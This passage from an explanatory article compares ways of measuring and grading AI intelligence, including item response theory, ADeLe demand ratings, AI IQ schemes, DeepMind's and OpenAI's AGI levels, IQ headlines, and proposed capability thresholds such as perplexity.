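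The method has practical advantages over counting correct answers. It can compare people who answered different questions, so a computer can choose harder questions for someone who is doing well. It also shows at which levels of ability a test measures precisely.

Item response theory does not require human test-takers, but it needs a group of some kind, because researchers estimate the items' difficulties from the group's answers. They often set the zero point at the group's average ability. If they add many stronger models to a sample, an older model's ability might fall from 1 to 0 even though its answers haven't changed. That shift is harmless as long as the items' difficulties shift by the same amount. But if the new and old test-takers find different items hard, as chatbots and students did on Zeinfeld's chemistry test, no single set of difficulties fits both groups.

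### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

An item's difficulty could also be rated from its content. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used a method called ADeLe to rate 16,108 questions from 20 AI benchmarks on 18 scales. Eleven scales concern cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five concern areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Time matters because ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one. They separately rated how hard each answer is to guess.

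Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. For example, in a well-known puzzle, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for reasoning with numbers. GPT-4o rated the questions using written descriptions and examples of each level. On a sample of questions, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with the levels that five people agreed on.

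To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues take the questions that demand this knowledge at least as much as anything else, and plot the model's success rate at each level of that demand. They fit a curve and define the model's ability as the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Llama 3.1 405B's ability was 4.3. It answered 62% of these questions correctly. Adding enough copies of the hardest questions would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3. Adding other models to the study wouldn't change it either.

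The ratings also show that some benchmarks don't measure what their names suggest. One set of civil-service questions, supposedly a test of logical reasoning, also demands a lot of several other abilities. A low score could therefore come from a lack of knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues then tried to predict which questions each of 15 models would get right. They compared a predictor based on the ratings with two others, one based on the words in each question and one made by training a language model on the questions. They measured accuracy as the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a question the model solved than to one it failed. Guessing gives 0.50 and perfect prediction gives 1.

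| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Words in the question | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The ratings' advantage is largest on new benchmarks, where a prediction is most useful and the predictor based on words does no better than guessing. But even the ratings put a failed question above a solved one about a quarter of the time, and they work less well for models that reason at length. On new benchmarks, accuracy was 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for o1. The battery had too few questions hard enough for o1, which partly explains the gap, and stronger models would need even harder ones.

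These scales still refer to people. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 can solve a question at level 2, one in 100 at level 3, and so on. Zhou and colleagues based this rule on rough education statistics and didn't give the questions to a sample of people. The rule would convert an ability of 4.3 into an IQ of 149, which about one person in 2,000 (10^3.3) reaches or exceeds, but the conversion would have no norm group behind it.

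The levels are also meant to have meaningful ratios, so that level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. That ratio, too, depends on the rule that each level means 10 times fewer successful people. If each level meant 100 times fewer, questions now at levels 6 and 3 would be at levels 3.5 and 2, a ratio of 1.75. The claim that a model succeeds half the time at a described level is much safer than any claim about ratios.

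### What a more general measure gives up

| Measure | What sets the difficulty | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| C-test | Shortest program for a series | Designers chose a suitable range |
| Universal intelligence | Shortest program for an environment | None |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Designers, after trials on people | Comparison for the number of actions |
| Item response theory | Answers of a group | Only if the group is human |
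| ADeLe | Written descriptions of levels | Rule of thumb for the levels |

Universal intelligence is the most general of these measures and the least informative. Even if someone could calculate a model's score as 0.13, a reader could not tell from it whether the model can reason as well as an adult or do any particular job. The C-test is practical, but it worked as a measure for people and not for a simple program. ARC-AGI-3 compares systems with people, which makes it easier to interpret but less independent of people.

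ADeLe offers the best compromise so far for predicting performance. Descriptions of tasks define its scores. On the knowledge scales, levels 4 and 5 correspond roughly to undergraduate and graduate education, so a manager can understand a natural-science score of 4.3 without knowing how any other model or person did. But the score doesn't rank the model among people, as an IQ is designed to do. That ranking still requires giving the same questions to a sample of people.

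## Grades of intelligence proposed for machines

IQ grades such as "high average" are ranges on a scale of test scores that a publisher has already collected from people. Most grades for machines began as lists of names and descriptions, with few or no test results to support them. The lists differ in what they grade, so the same system can be near the top of one and well below people on another.

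### An AI IQ and seven grades

Liu, Shi and Liu (2017), in *Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a single scale for people and machines, partly to judge whether AI is a threat. They divided intelligence into taking in knowledge (I), giving it out (O), storing it (S) and creating it (C), and defined an "AI IQ" as a weighted sum of the scores for these abilities:

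AI IQ = a × f(I) + b × f(O) + c × f(S) + d × f(C), where a + b + c + d = 100%

*A Study on Artificial Intelligence IQ and Standard Intelligent Model* (2015), an earlier paper on the same test, gives some of the questions. The tester reads out "What is nine plus twelve?", asks for the world's longest river, or requests a short story or a drawing of a rectangle. A correct answer earns 25 points. The system gets no points if it can't take in the question, needs more than three minutes, or lists the correct answer anywhere but first.

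| Test-taker | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Person aged 18 | 97 | – |
| Person aged 12 | 84.5 | – |
| Child aged 6 | 55.5 | – |
| Google | 26.5 | 47.28 |
| Baidu | 23.5 | 32.92 |
| Siri | – | 23.94 |

These scores aren't IQs in the usual sense. They rise with age, whereas the average six-year-old and the average 18-year-old both have a deviation IQ of 100. They also lack a norm group, since the 2015 paper mentions only three human test-takers. A search engine that can't hear or draw loses points however well it answers typed questions. Google's score below a six-year-old's therefore shows that it couldn't do some things a child can, but it doesn't place Google on a human scale.

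Liu and colleagues also sorted systems into seven grades:

| Grade | What the system does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takes in information or gives it out, but not both | None |
| 1 | Exchanges no information with people | Stones, drops of water |
| 2 | Exchanges information, but its knowledge never grows | A "smart" washing machine |
| 3 | Can gain new knowledge or programs | Phones, home computers |
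| 4 | Also shares knowledge over a network | Google Brain, websites |
| 5 | Also creates new knowledge | People |
| 6 | Has abilities that all approach infinity | A god |

The paper's definitions of the grades conflict with its formula, in which the grade depends only on the AI IQ. Under the definitions, two systems with an AI IQ of 40 would get grades 4 and 5 if only one of them scored any points for creating knowledge. The order of the lowest grades is also odd, because a stone ranks above a system that can take in information. Grades 2 to 4 are easy to check, but they mainly concern software updates and network connections. A phone can go up a grade by going online, without solving any problem it couldn't solve before.

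Grade 5 requires a judgement about creativity. In 2016 Google's program AlphaGo beat a world champion at the board game Go four games to one. Liu and colleagues still put it in grade 3, two grades below people, because Google hadn't let it play online and because its moves came from rules set by humans. They pointed out that a program that multiplies random numbers 361 times also produces a sequence nobody has seen before. They are right that novelty alone isn't creativity, but AlphaGo's moves were also good.

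### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, grade systems by how well they perform compared with people. They grade narrow systems, which do one kind of task, separately from general ones:

| Level | Required performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
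| 1 Emerging | Equal to or somewhat above an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2 Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3 Expert | 90th percentile | DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4 Exceptional | 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5 Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

Level 0 is for things without AI, such as calculators. Level 4 was "Virtuoso" until Morris and colleagues renamed it in September 2025.

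From Level 2 up, the comparison group is people who have the relevant skill, which makes the levels more demanding than they sound. Suppose one adult in ten can program. A model that matches the median programmer is better than 95% of all adults (half the programmers and everyone who can't program), but is rated only "Competent".

A general system must reach the percentile on "most" cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues didn't list the tasks or say how many count as most, except that the share would probably be very high but below 100%. They described their placements as approximate. Some are based on results, such as AlphaGo's match, while others are loose judgements. They rated DALL-E 2, which generates images, "Expert" because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but the criterion refers to skilled adults.

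Morris and colleagues rated the 2023 chatbots "Competent" at short essays and simple programs but "Emerging" at mathematics and most other tasks, and therefore "Emerging" overall. They wanted developers to publish these levels with each model. In DeepMind's 2026 framework, which Morris also worked on, Burnell and colleagues go further by reporting a percentile for each faculty and no overall level.

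### OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024 Bloomberg obtained an internal OpenAI list of five levels of AI. According to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), the lowest level is chatbots. The next three are reasoners, which solve problems as well as people do, agents, which can act, and innovators, which help people invent things. The top level, organizations, covers AI that could do a whole organization's work. The Edge Singapore, which carried the Bloomberg report, adds that OpenAI's leaders drew up the list and regarded it as a work in progress. They used "agent" to mean a system that could spend several days acting for a user.

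The short descriptions contain no test, score or comparison group, so people have to use their judgement to place a system on the list. The descriptions also mix ability with autonomy, so a reasoner could become an agent simply because a company lets it use a computer. Morris and colleagues avoid this by rating autonomy on a separate scale, which allows for people using even a very capable system only as a tool.

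OpenAI's list of five levels doesn't name superintelligence, and Fortune (2024) asked where it was supposed to fit. The list doesn't name AGI either. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that GPT-6 Astra marked the beginning of the "AGI era", but the five levels can't be used to confirm or contradict that claim.

### One profile, several grades

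Imagine a system with an uneven profile across ten abilities. Compared with skilled adults, it reaches the 99th percentile on three abilities, the 90th on another three and the 50th on two. It is slightly better than an unskilled person at learning new skills, and worse than one at remembering things for several weeks. Its level on DeepMind's scale depends on the meaning of "most":

| Abilities that must reach the level | Resulting level |
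|---|---|
| More than half | 3 Expert |
| At least 80% | 2 Competent |
| At least 90% | 1 Emerging |
| All | None |

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes levels that use the strictest of these rules, which requires a minimum score in every family of abilities. A system's score for each family is its worst result on any of the test batteries for that family. An extra battery can therefore lower the score but never raise it, so a system tested on more batteries may get a lower grade than an equally able one tested on fewer.

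On OpenAI's list, the imaginary system might be an innovator because it helps with inventions. But its poor memory might keep it from working alone for several days, and so from qualifying as an agent, one level lower. The list has no rule for a system that meets the standard for one level but not for the level below.

AlphaGo, to take a real example, is at Level 4 of 5 on DeepMind's scale for narrow systems but two grades below people on the scale of Liu and colleagues. The first grade is based on how well AlphaGo plays Go and the second on which functions it has, so the grades don't conflict. But someone who hears only "Level 4" or "grade 3" can't tell whether it refers to performance or functions.

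The schemes also differ on whether a system must improve itself to count as AGI. In *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, the level labelled "AGI" requires a system to keep improving itself without help. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) also counts self-improvement towards "Full AGI", and *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) reserves self-improvement for the highest of its three levels. A system that did everything as well as a human expert but never improved itself could be an "Expert AGI" under Morris and colleagues' scheme but not an AGI under the 2025 definition.

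Aguilera Briones used several definitions of AGI to assess the claim that the systems of 2023–2025 were already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many tasks. The claim held only if AGI meant good performance on a chosen set of tasks. It failed on DeepMind's levels, Hendrycks's battery and Chollet's measure of learning efficiency. Better test results alone wouldn't settle such a dispute, because the two sides are measuring different things.

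### "Genius" in the headlines

When GPT-5.6 scored 136 on Tracking AI's unpublished puzzles, 凤凰网 announced that it had crossed the "genius line" of 130. No IQ test has used "genius" as a grade since 1937, and even on Terman's 1916 scale, 136 was only "very superior". In a city of a million people, about 23,000 should have an IQ of 130 or more, and few of them are geniuses in the ordinary sense.

The main problem is that ordinary sense of "genius", which leads readers to expect original work of lasting importance. A matrix test requires finding the missing piece of a pattern that somebody else designed. A model may well do original work, but the evidence of genius would then be that work rather than the test score. The same article concedes that the test can't measure a model's factual reliability, its use of tools or its performance in a real job. The article's anecdotes about developers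 who got working software from a single prompt are thin evidence, but they are better evidence of usefulness than the score of 136.

CryptoSlate reported o3's score of 136 better in 2025, with a headline that the model had surpassed 98% of people. That percentage is slightly too low, but a percentile rank doesn't suggest originality. A year later, CryptoSlate described GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 150 as a "single, portable signal" of rising capability and expected it to influence budgets and hiring plans. A company would learn more for such plans by trying the model on its own work.

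### Grades as vocabulary and as thresholds

Aguilera Briones distinguishes several purposes a definition of AGI might serve. If people only need a shared vocabulary, they can tolerate some vagueness. "Expert at programming, competent at drawing" is useful shorthand as long as everyone knows the tasks and the comparison group. A grade that triggers a legal duty has to be much more precise, because companies will dispute cases near the threshold.

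Grades for particular dangers are a better basis for rules than grades of general intelligence. OpenAI assesses separately whether a model reaches a "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in AI self-improvement. In 2025 its safety advisory group reviewed o3's test results and decided that the model didn't reach the threshold in any of these areas. The same model scored 136 on Mensa Norway's public puzzles. That score would put o3 in the top human IQ category, but it doesn't show whether o3 could help someone make a biological weapon.

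OpenAI now also wants limits on overall capability. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that AI companies agree on thresholds and show they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company favours perplexity as the measure and calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ".

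Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the next three word fragments that actually appear, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. A model choosing between four equally likely options each time would have the same perplexity. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in this kind of prediction drives progress in AI generally, which would make perplexity a good basis for shared safety standards.

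The comparison with IQ is misleading because perplexity doesn't rank a model among people. Perplexity alone therefore can't show how far a model exceeds human intelligence, which is what OpenAI wants to limit. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic raised other objections, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026). He thinks that perplexity doesn't reflect a model's full range of abilities, that companies could game it, and that they might shift their efforts to later stages of training. A model could then become more capable without crossing the threshold. Anthropic prefers to use several measures at once.

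Any such threshold would need evidence that systems above it can do something dangerous or important that systems below it can't. It would also need a reliable test. Suppose a rule applies to systems that solve at least 90 of 100 sampled tasks. A system that solves 92% of such tasks in the long run would still score below 90 about one time in six. A developer who wanted to avoid the rule and could run the test four times with fresh tasks would get at least one score below 90 more than half the time. The rule therefore has to fix the number of attempts in advance.

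Aguilera Briones adds that a public standard should make clear who wrote it, who profits from the result, who certifies it and who may change it. OpenAI's proposal doesn't yet do this. Constantin notes that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI has also argued that AI at roughly present levels should face little extra regulation, so it has an interest in where the limits are set. That is a good reason for somebody else to do the certifying, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

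### Grades and moral status

A high grade wouldn't show that a machine has moral status, meaning that its treatment matters for its own sake. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1789 that the capacity to suffer is what counts, not the capacity to reason, and many philosophers who write about AI also look to sentience, the capacity for feelings such as pleasure and pain. Others, in a tradition that goes back to Immanuel Kant, emphasise agency, the capacity to act for reasons. Intelligence matters more on this view, since Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2014 associated self-awareness and responsiveness to reasons with higher intelligence. But having these capacities at all is different from scoring well on a test, and hardly anyone thinks that a person with an IQ of 130 has a higher moral status than a person with an IQ of 90. A mouse can suffer without qualifying for any grade, and a "Superhuman"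 system might feel nothing, because Morris and colleagues deliberately left consciousness and sentience out of their levels.
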